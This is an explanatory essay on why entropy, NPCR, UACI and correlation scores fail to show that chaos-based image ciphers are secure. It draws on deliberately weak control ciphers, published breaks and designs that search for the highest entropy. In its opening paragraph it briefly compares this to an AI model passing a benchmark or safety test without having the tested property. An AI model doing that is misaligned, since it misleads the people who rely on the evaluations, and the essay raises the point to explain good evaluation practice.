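# Whether a high entropy score shows that an image cipher is strong, and how AI evaluation reports can avoid the same mistake

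## How image ciphers are scored and what makes a cipher strong

An image cipher scrambles a digital picture, called the plain image, so that only someone with the right secret key can unscramble it. The scrambled result is called the cipher image, and in a good cipher it looks like the static on an untuned television. Over the past few decades, designers have published a great many of these ciphers for uses such as medical scans, satellite photographs, fingerprints and surveillance video. A large share of them use chaotic maps, which are short equations that are applied repeatedly and eventually give very different results if the starting values change slightly.

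Many people who propose a new image cipher argue that it is secure by computing a few statistics of the cipher image. The best known is information entropy, which measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the available shades of grey. It ranges from 0 to 8 bits for an ordinary greyscale image, and people customarily treat a score close to 8 as a sign of a strong cipher, but a weak cipher can score that high too. Similarly, an AI model may pass a benchmark or a safety test without having the property that the test was meant to measure.

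### Keys, attackers and the modern standard

Every cipher combines a procedure with a secret key, in practice a long random number. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything about the procedure except the key, because people publish, sell and reverse-engineer procedures, while a user can easily replace a key. Attacks differ in what else the attacker has. In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has only cipher images. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also has some of the matching plain images, perhaps because the sender later put a few of the photographs online. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks images, gets the cipher to encrypt them under the secret key, and studies the results. Li, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of a Chaotic Image Encryption Algorithm Based on Information Entropy*, list these among the usual settings for trying to break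 a chaotic cipher, along with chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the attacker can also ask for decryptions.

Chosen-plaintext attacks can be realistic. If a security camera encrypts whatever it films, anyone who can hold a printed picture in front of it has some control over the plaintext.

The modern definition of a strong cipher takes the form of a game. The attacker sends messages of their choice to a sealed box. Inside the box is either the cipher with a secret key, or a device that ignores each message and returns random bits of the right length. The attacker can send as many messages as time allows, choosing each one in the light of the earlier replies, and at the end has to guess which box it was. The measure of success is

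advantage = | P(guess "cipher" when it is the cipher) − P(guess "cipher" when it is random bits) |

A cipher meets the standard if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage. This rules out any cipher that always turns the same picture into the same cipher image, because an attacker could submit a picture twice and check whether the results match. A cipher that meets the standard therefore has to mix in something new at each use. Nobody has proved unconditionally that any practical cipher meets it. People trust AES, the encryption standard behind most secure web traffic, because it has survived a quarter of a century of public attempts to break it.

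One strategy for the attacker in this game is to compute the entropy of each reply and guess "cipher" if the value is abnormal for random bits. A strong cipher has to defeat that strategy, so a clearly abnormal score proves that the cipher has a defect. A normal score shows only that this one strategy failed. It is necessary for a strong cipher but doesn't prove strength, because a weak cipher can also produce one. The definition covers every feasible strategy, including those of an attacker who has read the design and picks pictures to exploit it. The usual table of results covers about four strategies, none of which uses any knowledge of the design.

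### The four statistics

For the entropy score, count how many pixels have each of the 256 grey values, and let p(i) be the share of pixels with value i. Then

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), summed over i = 0 to 255.

H is 0 if every pixel has the same value and reaches its maximum of 8 if all 256 values are equally common, because each p(i) is then 1/256. Ordinary pictures fall in between. *Image Encryption via Data-Identified Discrete Chaotic Maps* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a photograph of the Moon's surface as its test picture, and that photograph has an H of 6.7093.

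Two more statistics compare a pair of images, C₁ and C₂, pixel by pixel. With N pixels in each image,

NPCR = 100% × (number of positions where C₁ and C₂ differ) / N

UACI = 100% × Σ |C₁ − C₂| / (255 N)

NPCR, the number of pixels change rate, is the percentage of pixels that differ at all. UACI, the unified average changing intensity, is the average size of the difference as a percentage of the full range from black to white. Their ideal values are those expected for two independent random images. Two such images match by chance at each position one time in 256, so NPCR should be 255/256, or 99.6094%. The average difference between two random values from 0 to 255 is 85.33, and dividing that by 255 gives an ideal UACI of 33.4635%.

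Most designers use the pair to test how the cipher responds to a tiny change. They encrypt a picture, alter one pixel, encrypt it again under the same key, and compare the two cipher images. Sun and Wu (2025), in *A 3D-Cascading Crossing Coupling Framework for Hyperchaotic Map Construction*, explain that this tests resistance to differential attacks, in which an attacker encrypts two nearly identical pictures and looks for patterns in how the results differ. If a one-pixel change disturbs only a small patch of the cipher image, the attacker learns something about where the cipher sends that pixel. Values near the ideal are decent evidence that small changes spread, at least for the pictures and keys tested.

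Some papers compute NPCR and UACI on a different pair of images, which changes what the scores measure. In *An Ideal Random Number Generator Based on Quantum Fluctuations and Rotating Wheel*, Rana, Paul and Mandal (2026) compare each plain image with its own cipher image. Any fixed picture differs from random static at about 99.61% of its pixels, so a good NPCR here shows only that the cipher image resembles static. UACI depends on the brightness of the picture. A black or white pixel differs from a random value by 127.5 on average and a mid-grey pixel by only 64, so a perfectly random cipher image could score anywhere from about 25% to 50%. Rana and colleagues report 31.75% for a satellite picture and 41.80% for a fingerprint, and they rightly attribute the high values to the share of very dark or very bright pixels. But they present these figures as an analysis of differential attacks,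 which requires tracking how a small change to the plain image spreads through the cipher image. Each of their comparisons uses only one plain image, so there is no such change to track. Their table of rival methods also lists 36.86% alongside values such as 33.54% and 33.41%, which are close to the ideal for comparing two cipher images.

The last of the four is the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Take many pairs of adjacent pixels, call the two values x and y, and compute

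r = cov(x, y) / √(var(x) var(y))

In photographs, adjacent pixels are usually close in shade, and the correlation between them, r, is often above 0.9. For random static, r should be near 0.

### A recognisable picture with a perfect score

The formula for H uses only the number of pixels with each value, not their positions. Li and colleagues (2018) point out that H therefore stays the same if someone rearranges the pixels, or replaces every pixel of one value with a value that the picture did not contain before. So a huge number of different pictures can have the same score.

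Li and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with "Peppers" and "Lenna", two photographs that image researchers have used as test pictures for decades. Their versions measure 512 by 512 pixels and have flat histograms, meaning that each of the 256 grey values occurs exactly 1,024 times. Both pictures therefore have an entropy score of exactly 8, although they are unencrypted and plainly recognisable. The researchers then ran the two pictures through a cipher that only rearranges pixels and obtained three scrambled images, all with the same flat histogram and therefore the same score.

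Nobody would submit a readable picture as a cipher image, and other statistics would expose it. Neighbouring pixels in "Lenna" are still strongly correlated, and measuring entropy separately in small blocks takes some account of position. But a cipher can also be weak in ways that leave all the usual statistics looking good, as Stanek (2018) showed with a deliberately weak cipher in *Insufficient properties of image encryption algorithms*.

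Entropy does not depend on where pixels are in an image, which also mattered in the cipher that Li and colleagues (2018) analysed. The cipher used the entropy of the plain image to generate its keystream, the sequence of pseudorandom numbers that disguises the pixels. Its designers intended this to give even slightly different pictures entirely different keystreams, but it fails when pictures have the same entropy, as many do. Li and colleagues found that an attacker could recover the equivalent of the secret key, one operation at a time, in a version of the cipher with one round of scrambling instead of two.

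### What a random image scores

A perfect 8 is also not what random static gets. In a 256 by 256 image each grey value should turn up 256 times on average, but chance scatters the actual counts by about 16 either way, and any unevenness pulls the entropy below 8. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) contains a derivation of the average shortfall for the general case of N observations in K categories. To leading order, a category with probability p contributes (1 − p)/(2N), and over all K categories these contributions add up to (K − 1)/(2N). That figure is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, so dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. With 256 grey values,

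average score of a random image ≈ 8 − 255 / (2N ln 2)

The scatter around this average follows from a related approximation. The shortfall of any one nearly even image is close to χ²/(2N ln 2), where χ² is the chi-square statistic, a standard measure of how far a set of counts departs from perfect evenness. For random images χ² averages 255 with a standard deviation of about 22.6. The results for common sizes are:

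| Image size | Pixels (N) | Average score of a random image | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 16,384 | 7.989 | 0.001 |
| 256 × 256 | 65,536 | 7.9972 | 0.00025 |
| 512 × 512 | 262,144 | 7.9993 | 0.00006 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 7.9998 | 0.00002 |

Doubling the width and height of the test picture raises the score from 7.9972 to 7.9993 without any change in the cipher, a much larger increase than most of the differences in papers' comparison tables. The flat "Lenna" scores exactly 8, about 11 standard deviations above the average for random static of its size. Past a certain point, a higher score is evidence against randomness, so an attacker in the guessing game who received this image would know at once that it did not come from the random device.

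### Reading the tables in recent papers

Researchers still offer these scores as evidence. Rana and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that an algorithm is "considered secure if the entropy of the encrypted image is close to" the upper limit. They sensibly warn that smaller images score lower, so only scores from images of equal size should be compared. Their five cipher images, from a QR code to a panda, all score 7.997. They do not give the image sizes, but a random image's score rounds to 7.997 if it has between roughly 53,000 and 74,000 pixels, and a 256 by 256 image falls in that range. If the images were that size, any adequate source of random noise would produce the same five scores.

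Sun and Wu's entropy table also leaves out the image sizes. Their own cipher scores 7.9993 in each of the red, green and blue channels, and an earlier scheme scores 7.9972, 7.9972 and 7.9970. We can't be sure without the sizes, but random images score about 7.9993 at 512 by 512 pixels and about 7.997 at 256 by 256, so the table most likely ranks the schemes by the size of their test images.

Sun and Wu also report an NPCR of 96.61%, compared with 99.60% to 99.63% for rival ciphers, and call the result competitive. That score would mean that about 3.4% of pixels stayed the same after a one-pixel change, nearly nine times the share expected by chance. It is probably a misprint for 99.61%, although it appears in the abstract, the text and the table. If 3.4% of pixels had stayed the same and the rest had changed at random, UACI would have dropped to about 32.5%, but they report 33.46%. They acknowledge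 that tests under other threat models would strengthen the case for their cipher.

The May 2026 preprint by Li and colleagues (2026) gives the size of its test image, 256 by 256 pixels, so its entropy scores can be compared with those of random images. Their method uses machine learning to recover a chaotic map from data, then encrypts with the recovered map. It scores 7.9976, against 7.9972 for a version with fixed parameters. Random images of that size average 7.9972, so the fixed version matches the average and the new method is about 1.6 standard deviations above it. Two other maps scored 7.9970 and 7.9974. All four scores are within the normal variation for random images and give no grounds for ranking the maps. Li and colleagues call the first two results nearly identical and conclude that the new method does not reduce randomness. The scores support little more than that, but Li and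 colleagues also take the high score to mean that the pixel values hold no exploitable statistical features.

They also report a chi-square test of the histogram, which the cipher image passes with χ² = 212.8. This test measures the same unevenness as the entropy score on a different scale, so the result is not independent evidence. Putting 212.8 into the approximation above gives an entropy of about 7.9977, within one unit in the last digit of the score they reported.

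The paper's other statistics look worse when compared with a measure of scatter. The one-pixel test used 50 altered copies of the picture, each with the last bit of a single pixel flipped, and compared each copy's cipher image with the original cipher image.

| Statistic | Average for random 256 × 256 images | Standard deviation | Reported by Li and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy score | 7.9972 | 0.00025 | 7.9976 |
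| NPCR, one-pixel change | 99.6094% | 0.024 points | 99.0265% to 99.9832% |
| UACI, one-pixel change | 33.4635% | 0.092 points | 31.1547% to 36.1297% |
| Horizontal correlation, 5,000 pairs | 0 | 0.014 | 0.0818 |

Two random images of this size agree at about 256 positions. In one of the 50 trials the cipher images agreed at 638 positions, and in another at only 11. Both results lie at least 15 standard deviations from the average for random images, and the most extreme UACI results are even further out. The paper describes the averages over all 50 trials, 99.6556% for NPCR and 33.5824% for UACI, as close to the theoretical values, but they look close because high and low results partly cancel. It also calls the correlation of 0.08 close to 0, though it is nearly six standard deviations away. A reader who knows the ideal values but not how far random images stray from them can therefore mistake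 a departure from randomness for a pass. These departures don't show that anyone can recover a picture from the cipher.

*A Hybrid Quantum-Chaos Theory Approach to Image Encryption Using Reservoir Computing* (Kadir, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, is a cruder example of the same problem. It presents UACI values of about 0.49 as a sign that the encryption mixes pixel values well. As with entropy, a higher UACI doesn't mean a stronger cipher. The target is the value for random images, which is 0.3346 on this scale, and 0.49 is far above it.

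### Why designers use the scores at all

These statistics are worth computing because a low score can reveal an elementary fault. If some grey values are clearly more common than others in a cipher image, something about the plain image or the key has probably leaked, and an attacker can start from there. The calculation takes a fraction of a second and needs no expertise in breaking ciphers.

In the comparison table of Rana and colleagues, AES, the most heavily studied cipher listed, has the lowest entropy, 7.869, and a horizontal correlation of 0.270. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes. If a program encrypts every block separately under the same key, identical blocks in the picture become identical blocks in the cipher image, and the outlines of flat areas remain visible. Textbooks warn against using AES this way, and standard methods avoid the problem. This is very probably what happened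 here, since AES in one of its recommended modes should score like random static. The low score reveals a real flaw in how someone applied AES, but it is no reason to rank AES below a new design with a score of 7.997.

Rana and colleagues also used the score sensibly on their own design. When they replaced the physics-based sequence that drives their scrambling with one from an arbitrary seed, the entropy of the encrypted panda image fell from 7.997 to 7.984. For a 256 by 256 image, that drop is about 50 standard deviations, which is too large to be chance, so a designer who saw it would be right to look for the fault.

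## Weak ciphers that score as well as strong ones

One way to test whether a good entropy score indicates security is to compute the score for an obviously weak cipher. Stanek did this in response to ECCHC, an image cipher that Dawahdeh, Yaakob and bin Othman published in 2018. They had justified its security with three statistics, including entropy, computed for a few sample pictures.

### A checkerboard that encrypts to itself

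ECCHC combines elliptic-curve cryptography, which lets two people agree on a secret over an open line, with the Hill cipher, a method from 1929 that encrypts numbers by multiplying them by a secret matrix. The agreed secret supplies four numbers from 0 to 255. These form a 2 × 2 matrix K, and K in turn determines a 4 × 4 matrix M, written here in blocks with I for the identity matrix:

M = [ K, I − K ; I + K, −K ]

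The cipher takes the picture four pixels at a time, multiplies each group by M and keeps the remainders after division by 256. M is its own inverse, so the recipient decrypts by multiplying by M again.

Stanek found several faults in this cipher. Four numbers from 0 to 255 allow only 2³² keys (about 4.3 billion), compared with at least 2¹²⁸ for AES, and an ordinary computer can try them all in minutes. The elliptic-curve half doesn't help, however strong the curve, because an attacker can ignore it and search for the four numbers. The cipher is also linear, meaning that each output is a sum of fixed multiples of the inputs. An attacker who knows one group of four pixels before and after encryption therefore has four equations in four unknowns, which is usually enough to find the key.

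The oddest fault is that the cipher leaves any group of four equal pixels unchanged under every possible key. If p is a pair of equal pixels, the whole group is p on top of p. The top half of the result is Kp + (I − K)p = p, and the bottom half is (I + K)p − Kp = p, so the key cancels out. Stanek's checkerboard consists entirely of such groups, so it encrypts to itself. In a drawing with areas of flat colour, only the edges change. The black margins of a medical scan would also stay the same.

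### A cipher with 256 keys

Stanek then designed an even weaker cipher, the Deliberately Weak Cipher (DWC). It also works on groups of four pixels. It mixes each group with the group's position number, which anyone can work out, and applies an 8-bit key to just one of the four pixels. It then applies a scrambling step borrowed from AES. AES adds secret key material around every such step, but the DWC's version involves no key, so anyone can undo it. They can then remove the position number and see three of every four pixels without the key. Recovering the remaining quarter of the picture takes at most 256 guesses at the key.

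A cipher like this is useful as a known-weak control, which is a system that certainly lacks some property. A researcher tests the control for that property to see whether it fails. Stanek ran both ciphers on the same four 256 by 256 pixel pictures. The table also shows how many standard deviations (SD) each score lies from the average for random images of that size.

| Picture | ECCHC entropy | Compared with random images | DWC entropy | Compared with random images |
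|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lenna" (photograph) | 7.9947 | 10 SD below | 7.9974 | 0.8 SD above |
| "Baboon" (photograph) | 7.9965 | 2.8 SD below | 7.9971 | 0.4 SD below |
| Checkerboard | 1.0000 | thousands of SD below | 7.9979 | 2.8 SD above |
| Drawing | 1.6929 | thousands of SD below | 7.9979 | 2.8 SD above |

On the two photographs, the DWC scores exactly as random static would. It also does well on the other two statistics that ECCHC's designers used: UACI, measured between the plain image and its cipher image, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses in decibels how closely one picture resembles another. For a picture made only of black and white pixels, a perfectly random cipher image should give a UACI of 50% and a ratio of 4.7627 decibels. The DWC's checkerboard gave 50.0049% and 4.7623 decibels.

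The two scores of 7.9979 are, if anything, slightly too high. Only one or two random images in a thousand would have pixel values spread that evenly, and the regular sequence of position numbers is probably the cause. Someone who knew how much the scores of random images normally vary might have become suspicious, but only after testing the cipher on something other than a photograph.

The choice of pictures matters even more for ECCHC. In a photograph of a face or an animal's fur, four consecutive pixels are rarely identical, so the matrix combines varied numbers and the remainders are spread across the whole range. The fault appears in pictures with flat areas. Testing a single drawing would have exposed it, but a designer who tests only the usual photographs will never see a score of 1.0000.

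Even on the photograph "Lenna", ECCHC scored only 7.9947, and a random image would essentially never score that low. The entropy test could have caught a bad cipher here, but "close to 8" was too loose a reading of the result.

The DWC is a harder case, because no stricter reading of the entropy scores would have exposed its weakness on the photographs. Entropy is calculated from a single cipher image, so it doesn't reflect the number of keys or the fact that anyone can reverse the scrambling. Stanek notes that the DWC's key could even be fixed as a public constant, which would give an encoding with excellent statistics and no security. Stanek concludes that suitable statistical values are "necessary but by no means sufficient" for secure encryption.

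### XOR schemes against a chaotic map

A long key doesn't make these statistics any more informative. *Weaknesses in Security Considerations Related to Chaos-Based Image Encryption* (Hütter, Preishuber and colleagues, 2016) had already shown this with insecure schemes whose keys ran to 256 bits. Those schemes matter here because the DWC is open to an objection. It has only 256 possible keys, and papers on image ciphers normally count the keys too, so it would fail that check immediately. ECCHC should have failed it as well.

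Their schemes rely on XOR, an operation that flips the bits of a pixel wherever the key has a 1. The simplest repeats a 32-bit key across the picture. Another, called XOR-followers, encrypts each bit using a fixed key and the bits that come after it in the picture. For comparison, the researchers used the baker's map, a chaotic map that cuts a picture into strips, stretches them and stacks them up. One version only moves pixels around, and another also changes their values. They encrypted 128 pictures of 512 by 512 pixels under 100 random keys each, so every average covers 12,800 cipher images. This experiment is much larger than Stanek's, which reports one score per picture.

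NPCR and UACI gave the most misleading results. XOR-followers with a 32-bit key had the best average on both, ahead of both versions of the baker's map, although outlines of the original seem to be visible in the sample cipher image. Both statistics compared each plain image with its own cipher image, as in Rana and colleagues' work, so they don't show how small changes spread.

NPCR can be almost uninformative even as a measure of difference. XORing a pixel with any key byte except zero changes its value, so a random four-byte key repeated across the picture will change about 99.6% of the pixels on average, which is the ideal score. Hütter and colleagues found that "Lenna" was still recognisable after this encryption. The same scheme had a very poor UACI score, so UACI did add information in that case.

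Correlation and histogram variance separated the schemes better. The correlation between neighbouring pixels was about 0.003 for the baker's map, about 0.04 for XOR-followers even with the longest key, and worse for the simpler schemes. Histogram variance, which measures how unevenly the pixels are spread over the grey values, was excellent only for the version of the baker's map that changes pixel values. The version that only moves pixels did worse than the insecure schemes, because moving pixels doesn't change the histogram.

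Hütter and colleagues did not compute entropy in this experiment, but histogram variance measures nearly the same thing, so entropy would probably also have distinguished the XOR schemes from the better chaotic one. Their results are therefore weaker evidence against entropy than Stanek's. They are strong evidence against NPCR and against relying on any statistic without a fixed pass threshold. A correlation of 0.04 is clearly worse than 0.003, but a designer who sees only the 0.04 may well call it close to 0, as Li and colleagues did with 0.08 in their 2026 preprint.

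The cipher that scored best on histogram variance was not strong either. It follows a design by Fridrich that several researchers had already published attacks on. The experiment included no standard cipher such as AES, so it mostly compares weak ciphers with one another, and their ranking changes with the statistic used.

Preishuber, Hütter, Katzenbeisser and Uhl extended the work in 2018 with four insecure schemes. The statistics they tried included entropy, according to Li, Zhang and Xie (2019), in *When an attacker meets a cipher-image in 2018*. Ma, Li and Ou (2019) outline the results in *Cryptanalysis of an Image Block Encryption Algorithm Based on Chaotic Maps*. Some schemes with very poor security produced cipher images with an entropy of 8, and all four had values above 99% in the NPCR test, comparable to the best in the literature on chaotic ciphers. An entropy of exactly 8 would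 be abnormal for random data, so the figure is presumably rounded, which leaves open whether these images would have matched random static as closely as the DWC's did.

### Why feedback is enough for good scores

These insecure schemes are simple, and a designer of chaotic ciphers could reasonably say that real proposals look nothing like them. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Cryptanalysis for a family of plaintext-non-delayed chaotic ciphers*, chose an example with the structure that such designers do use. It shuffles the pixels, changes their values and shuffles them again, and it does all this twice. In the middle stage, the new value of pixel k is

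C(k) = (P(k) − C(k−1) − K(k)) mod 256

Here P(k) is the pixel being encrypted, K(k) is the next number from the keystream, C(k−1) is the encrypted value of the previous pixel, and "mod 256" means the remainder after division by 256.

Wang and Yu encrypted two pictures and computed the usual statistics.

| Statistic | "Boy" | "Cameraman" |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy before encryption | 3.0622 | 4.9295 |
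| Entropy after encryption | 7.9866 | 7.9874 |
| NPCR | 99.1782% | 99.4213% |
| UACI | 33.4051% | 33.5664% |
| Largest correlation after encryption | 0.0161 | 0.0344 |

The researchers judged that the cipher met every indicator, and they broke it with four attacks, two of them new. Each new attack needs one more pair of plain and cipher images than the picture has pixels, or 16,385 pairs for a 128 by 128 picture. That is a lot to collect by hand, but not for an attacker who can connect a computer to the encrypting device. Both new attacks also assume that the attacker can get cipher images of their choice decrypted, which is more access than a chosen-plaintext attack requires.

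They attribute the good scores to the term C(k−1), which feeds each encrypted pixel into the next, so every encrypted pixel depends indirectly on all the plain pixels before it. Raising one plain pixel by 1 raises its encrypted value by 1, lowers the next by 1, raises the one after that by 1, and so on to the end of the picture. NPCR counts all of these pixels as changed. The second round carries the change to the earlier pixels, and together with the shuffling between rounds, it varies the sizes of the differences enough to bring UACI close to its ideal.

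But the differences in this chain are completely regular. Subtracting one cipher image from the other cancels the keystream, so the secret numbers K(k) don't hide the pattern. NPCR records only whether each pixel changed, so a regular pattern of changes can score as high as an unpredictable one.

Wang and Yu go further and write that any cipher with such a feedback term "will definitely" meet the statistical standards. That is probably too strong, because the flat histogram must also depend a good deal on the keystream, and a poor keystream could make it uneven. But the feedback term is a convincing explanation for why so many published ciphers pass, since Wang and Yu report that all the designs they examined have this kind of feedback.

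Their own example meets designers' usual loose standard of closeness to an ideal value, but it fails a comparison with random images. The tables don't give the size of the pictures. Entropy scores of 7.9866 and 7.9874 are fairly normal for random images of 128 by 128 pixels, but about 40 standard deviations too low for 256 by 256. Even at the smaller size, the NPCR for "Boy" is almost nine standard deviations below the random average. The DWC's results on photographs are therefore still the better evidence that a weak cipher can match random static on entropy.

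Wang and Yu also propose a repair, which adds earlier plain pixels to the formula. They argue that the new scheme is secure because their chain attack and an attack that builds a codebook no longer work on it. Resisting the attacks that broke the previous version is also necessary for security, but other attacks may still work.

### Breaks of published proposals

Li and colleagues (2018) analysed an entropy-based cipher that its designers, Ye and colleagues, had supported with entropy scores, flat histograms and low correlations. Another fault becomes visible when two images with equal entropy get the same keystream. Changing a bit of the plain image can affect bits of the same or higher place value in the cipher image, but never lower ones. Li and colleagues point out that this is true however many rounds the cipher runs.

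A routine one-pixel test would probably miss the fault. Changing one pixel usually shifts the picture's entropy slightly, which changes the keystream and therefore almost the whole cipher image, so NPCR comes out high. An attacker who has read the design will instead pick two pictures that differ slightly but have the same entropy, and therefore the same keystream.

The key recovery applies only to the one-round version of the cipher, and Li and colleagues illustrate it on a picture of 8 by 8 pixels. The designers specified two rounds. Li and colleagues left that version out because the derivation would be very complex and because they thought the known faults were already enough to reject the design. Those faults are a good enough reason not to use the cipher, but the one-round attack doesn't prove that anyone can recover the key of the full version. Most ciphers get their strength from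 repeating rounds, and cryptographers can break even AES if they remove enough of them.

*Cryptanalysis of Image Ciphers With Permutation-Substitution Network and Chaos* (Chen, Chen and Zhou, 2020) describes a single attack that breaks 12 published image ciphers, however many rounds of encryption they use. All 12 rearrange pixels or bits and XOR the result with a secret mask. Both operations are linear with respect to XOR, and a sequence of linear steps is still linear, so adding rounds doesn't remove the weakness. Using more elaborate chaotic maps or inserting random pixels before encryption doesn't remove it either. The attack requires access to decryptions and works only on ciphers whose keystream doesn't depend on the image. Chen and colleagues note that many broken image ciphers had passed the usual statistical tests.

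The entropy-based cipher shows that making the keystream depend on the picture isn't a reliable defence. Ma and colleagues broke a similar cipher that uses the average pixel value instead of the entropy. Many pictures share the same average, and five chosen plain images were enough to obtain an equivalent key, at least for decrypting pictures with a matching average. The cipher's designers had reported good results for histogram, correlation, entropy, NPCR and UACI, but Ma and colleagues reject each of these as evidence of security.

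Most proposals have probably never faced a determined attacker. Li, Zhang and Xie found about 1,000 publications on image encryption from 2018 alone, while the papers that attacked image ciphers that year were few enough for them to survey almost all. Chen and colleagues searched paper titles in September 2019 and found about 195 on attacks across all years. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the first search was much broader, but the gap is so large that the absence of a published break is only weak evidence that a particular image cipher is secure, even though it is strong evidence for AES.

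Some designers add a test that sounds closer to a real attack. They encrypt an all-black picture, an all-white one and sometimes a grey one, and if the results look like noise, they conclude that the cipher resists chosen-plaintext attacks. Salaheldin, Zayyan and El-Henawy (2024), in *On Cryptanalysis Techniques in Chaos-based Cryptography*, tried this test on a linear congruential generator, which makes each new number by multiplying the last one by a constant, adding another constant and taking a remainder. Textbooks warn against using it for encryption because its output is easy to predict. The generator still passed the test, turning all three pictures into noise with flat histograms. Salaheldin and colleagues make the same point with a linear feedback shift register, a similarly simple device that produces a stream of bits.

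The black-and-white test has some value, since it would have failed ECCHC, which leaves an all-black picture unchanged. But a chosen-plaintext attacker also studies what the encrypted images reveal about the key, and the test doesn't measure that.

### The reply that the scores are only necessary conditions

Designers can reasonably answer all these examples by saying that nobody offers an entropy score as proof of security, and that reporting this necessary condition only rules out an elementary fault. In its guide to testing random number generators, the US standards agency NIST (2010) similarly describes statistical tests as a possible first step and warns that they "cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis", the work of trying to break the design.

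The logic of the reply is sound. How much a pass should raise anyone's confidence depends on how often weak ciphers pass as well:

odds of "strong" after a pass = odds before × P(pass if strong) / P(pass if weak)

If one proposal in ten is strong, and all the strong ones and nine in ten of the weak ones pass, then a pass raises the probability that a cipher is strong only from 10% to 11%. If only one weak cipher in a hundred passed, a pass would raise it to 92%. We don't know how many weak ciphers pass, but the share is probably closer to nine in ten. Feedback and a decent keystream are usually enough for a pass, and designers normally repair a draft that fails before publishing it. A failure is much stronger evidence that a cipher is weak, because strong ciphers almost never fail.

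For some purposes, an image cipher doesn't need to produce a flat histogram. Li and colleagues (2018) mention pay television, where a cipher that only rearranges pixels may be good enough to keep out people who haven't paid, although it leaves the histogram unchanged. A flat histogram is still necessary for a cipher to be strong under the modern definition.

The reply is wrong about how designers use the scores. *An image encryption scheme using 4-D chaotic system and cellular automaton* states that an image with entropy near 8 must look like random noise and so "will resist any type of statistical and cryptographic attack". The DWC is a counterexample to that claim. *Research on Image Encryption with Multi-Level Keys* takes entropy closer to the ideal to mean that the encrypted images are "more resistant to attacks". *Dual-Region Encryption Model Based on a 3D-MNFC Chaotic System and Logistic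 Map* reports the highest entropy among the schemes it compares and presents this as evidence that the model can withstand "more advanced network attacks".

*Generative Adversarial Network and Chaotic Map-Based Multi-Layer Medical Image Encryption* makes a more technical version of the claim, that high entropy reduces the correlation between neighbouring pixels and so provides resistance to differential cryptanalysis. The first step fails because the flat-histogram version of "Lenna" has the maximum score, although its neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The second fails because differential cryptanalysis depends on how a small change to the plain image spreads, which can't be measured from a single cipher image.

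Other papers are somewhat more careful. *Novel Image Encryption Scheme Based on Fireworks Algorithm and Reversible Convolution* claims "strong resistance to entropy-based attacks". That is closer to what the score can support, but the paper adds that the score confirms excellent encryption performance. *A novel image encryption framework using Wireworld cellular automaton* infers "a high level of security" from entropy near 8, then makes the narrower claim that the encrypted image resists statistical attacks. Its four cipher images score between 7.9971 and 7.9975, which are ordinary values for random images of 256 by 256 pixels, but the paper treats them as a sign of more randomness and security than an earlier method provides. These papers aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common such claims are, but they do show that some designers present the score as much more than a necessary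 condition.

*A 4D hyperchaotic image encryption scheme using Circular Radius–Angle Transformation* makes one of the narrower claims, that entropy near 8 means the algorithm is "robust against attacks based on information entropy". It reports scores of 7.9987, 7.9982 and 7.9988 for the red, green and blue channels of one encrypted colour picture, labelled 2.1.11. The label matches a 512 by 512 pixel picture in a widely used University of Southern California collection. If the designers used it at that size, the three scores are between 8 and 18 standard deviations below the average for random images, and a designer who treated high entropy as a necessary condition for a strong cipher would have concluded that this one had failed.

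## Ciphers selected for the highest entropy

Most designers build a cipher first and compute its entropy score afterwards. Some instead have a program search for a high score while it encrypts. In 2012, Abdullah, Enayatifar and Lee encrypted the same picture several times with a chaotic map and used a genetic algorithm to choose a version. They selected for low correlation between neighbouring pixels and, by some accounts, high entropy.

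A genetic algorithm is a search method loosely modelled on breeding. The program starts with a set of candidates and rates each one with a formula called the fitness function. It keeps the best, makes new candidates by combining parts of two old ones (crossover) or changing parts of one (mutation), and rates them again. After enough rounds, the remaining candidates usually rate far better than the original ones, but only on what the fitness function measures. If the fitness function measures entropy, the program will find images with flat histograms.

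Later designers applied the idea at different points in the cipher. *Chaos-based image encryption using a hybrid genetic algorithm and a DNA sequence* (Enayatifar, Abdullah and Isnin, 2014) uses entropy to choose a mask, a pattern that the cipher combines with the picture. The genetic algorithm in *Image Encryption Based on a Genetic Algorithm and a Chaotic System* (Zhang, Wang and Cheng, 2015) picks the encrypted image with the highest entropy, the lowest correlation and the best resistance to differential attacks. In *A modified method for image encryption based on chaotic map* (Ghazvini, Mirzadi and Parvar, 2020), the cipher also starts from a set of encrypted images and sends the best one the search finds.

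Others tune the chaotic map itself. Kaur (2019) did this with several search methods in *Development of Efficient Color Image Encryption Techniques Using Evolutionary Approaches*. One of the resulting schemes uses the entropy of the encrypted image as its only fitness function. Designers were still optimising the parameters of chaotic maps in 2025, as in *A compressed image encryption algorithm leveraging optimized 3D chaotic maps*.

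### One design step by step

Shen and Shan (2024), in *An Efficient Image Cryptosystem Utilizing Difference Matrix and Genetic Algorithm*, describe their search in enough detail to follow. They use entropy alone as the fitness function, because the correlation depends on which pixels happen to be in the sample. Their test pictures measure 256 by 256 pixels, and encryption goes as follows:

1. The cipher generates pseudorandom numbers from the secret key and the sum of the picture's pixel values. It uses them to flip bits, rearrange the pixels and XOR each pixel with a pseudorandom number and the previous encrypted pixel. The picture is now encrypted, and Shen and Shan say that it already looks fairly random.
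2. The program divides this cipher image into 16 parts. Working on one part at a time, it swaps the last few bits of neighbouring pixels, which might turn the values 178 and 46 into 182 and 42. It tries two patterns of swaps on each part, giving 32 versions of the image, and keeps the one with the highest entropy.
3. It divides that image into 32 parts and flips the last few bits of the pixels in one part at a time, which might turn 178 into 141. Two patterns for each part give 64 versions, and again it keeps the one with the highest entropy.
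4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to 20 rounds, so it may compare as many as 1,920 versions. The recipient has to undo the changes, so the program records its choices as a second key, which is different for every picture.

The encrypted "Lenna" has an entropy of 7.99888. Shen and Shan note that this is higher than the scores of most rival methods they list, and conclude that the even spread of pixel values increases security. But by their own account, the picture was already properly encrypted before the search began. The search then compared images by entropy and kept the highest, so the final score mainly shows how well the search worked.

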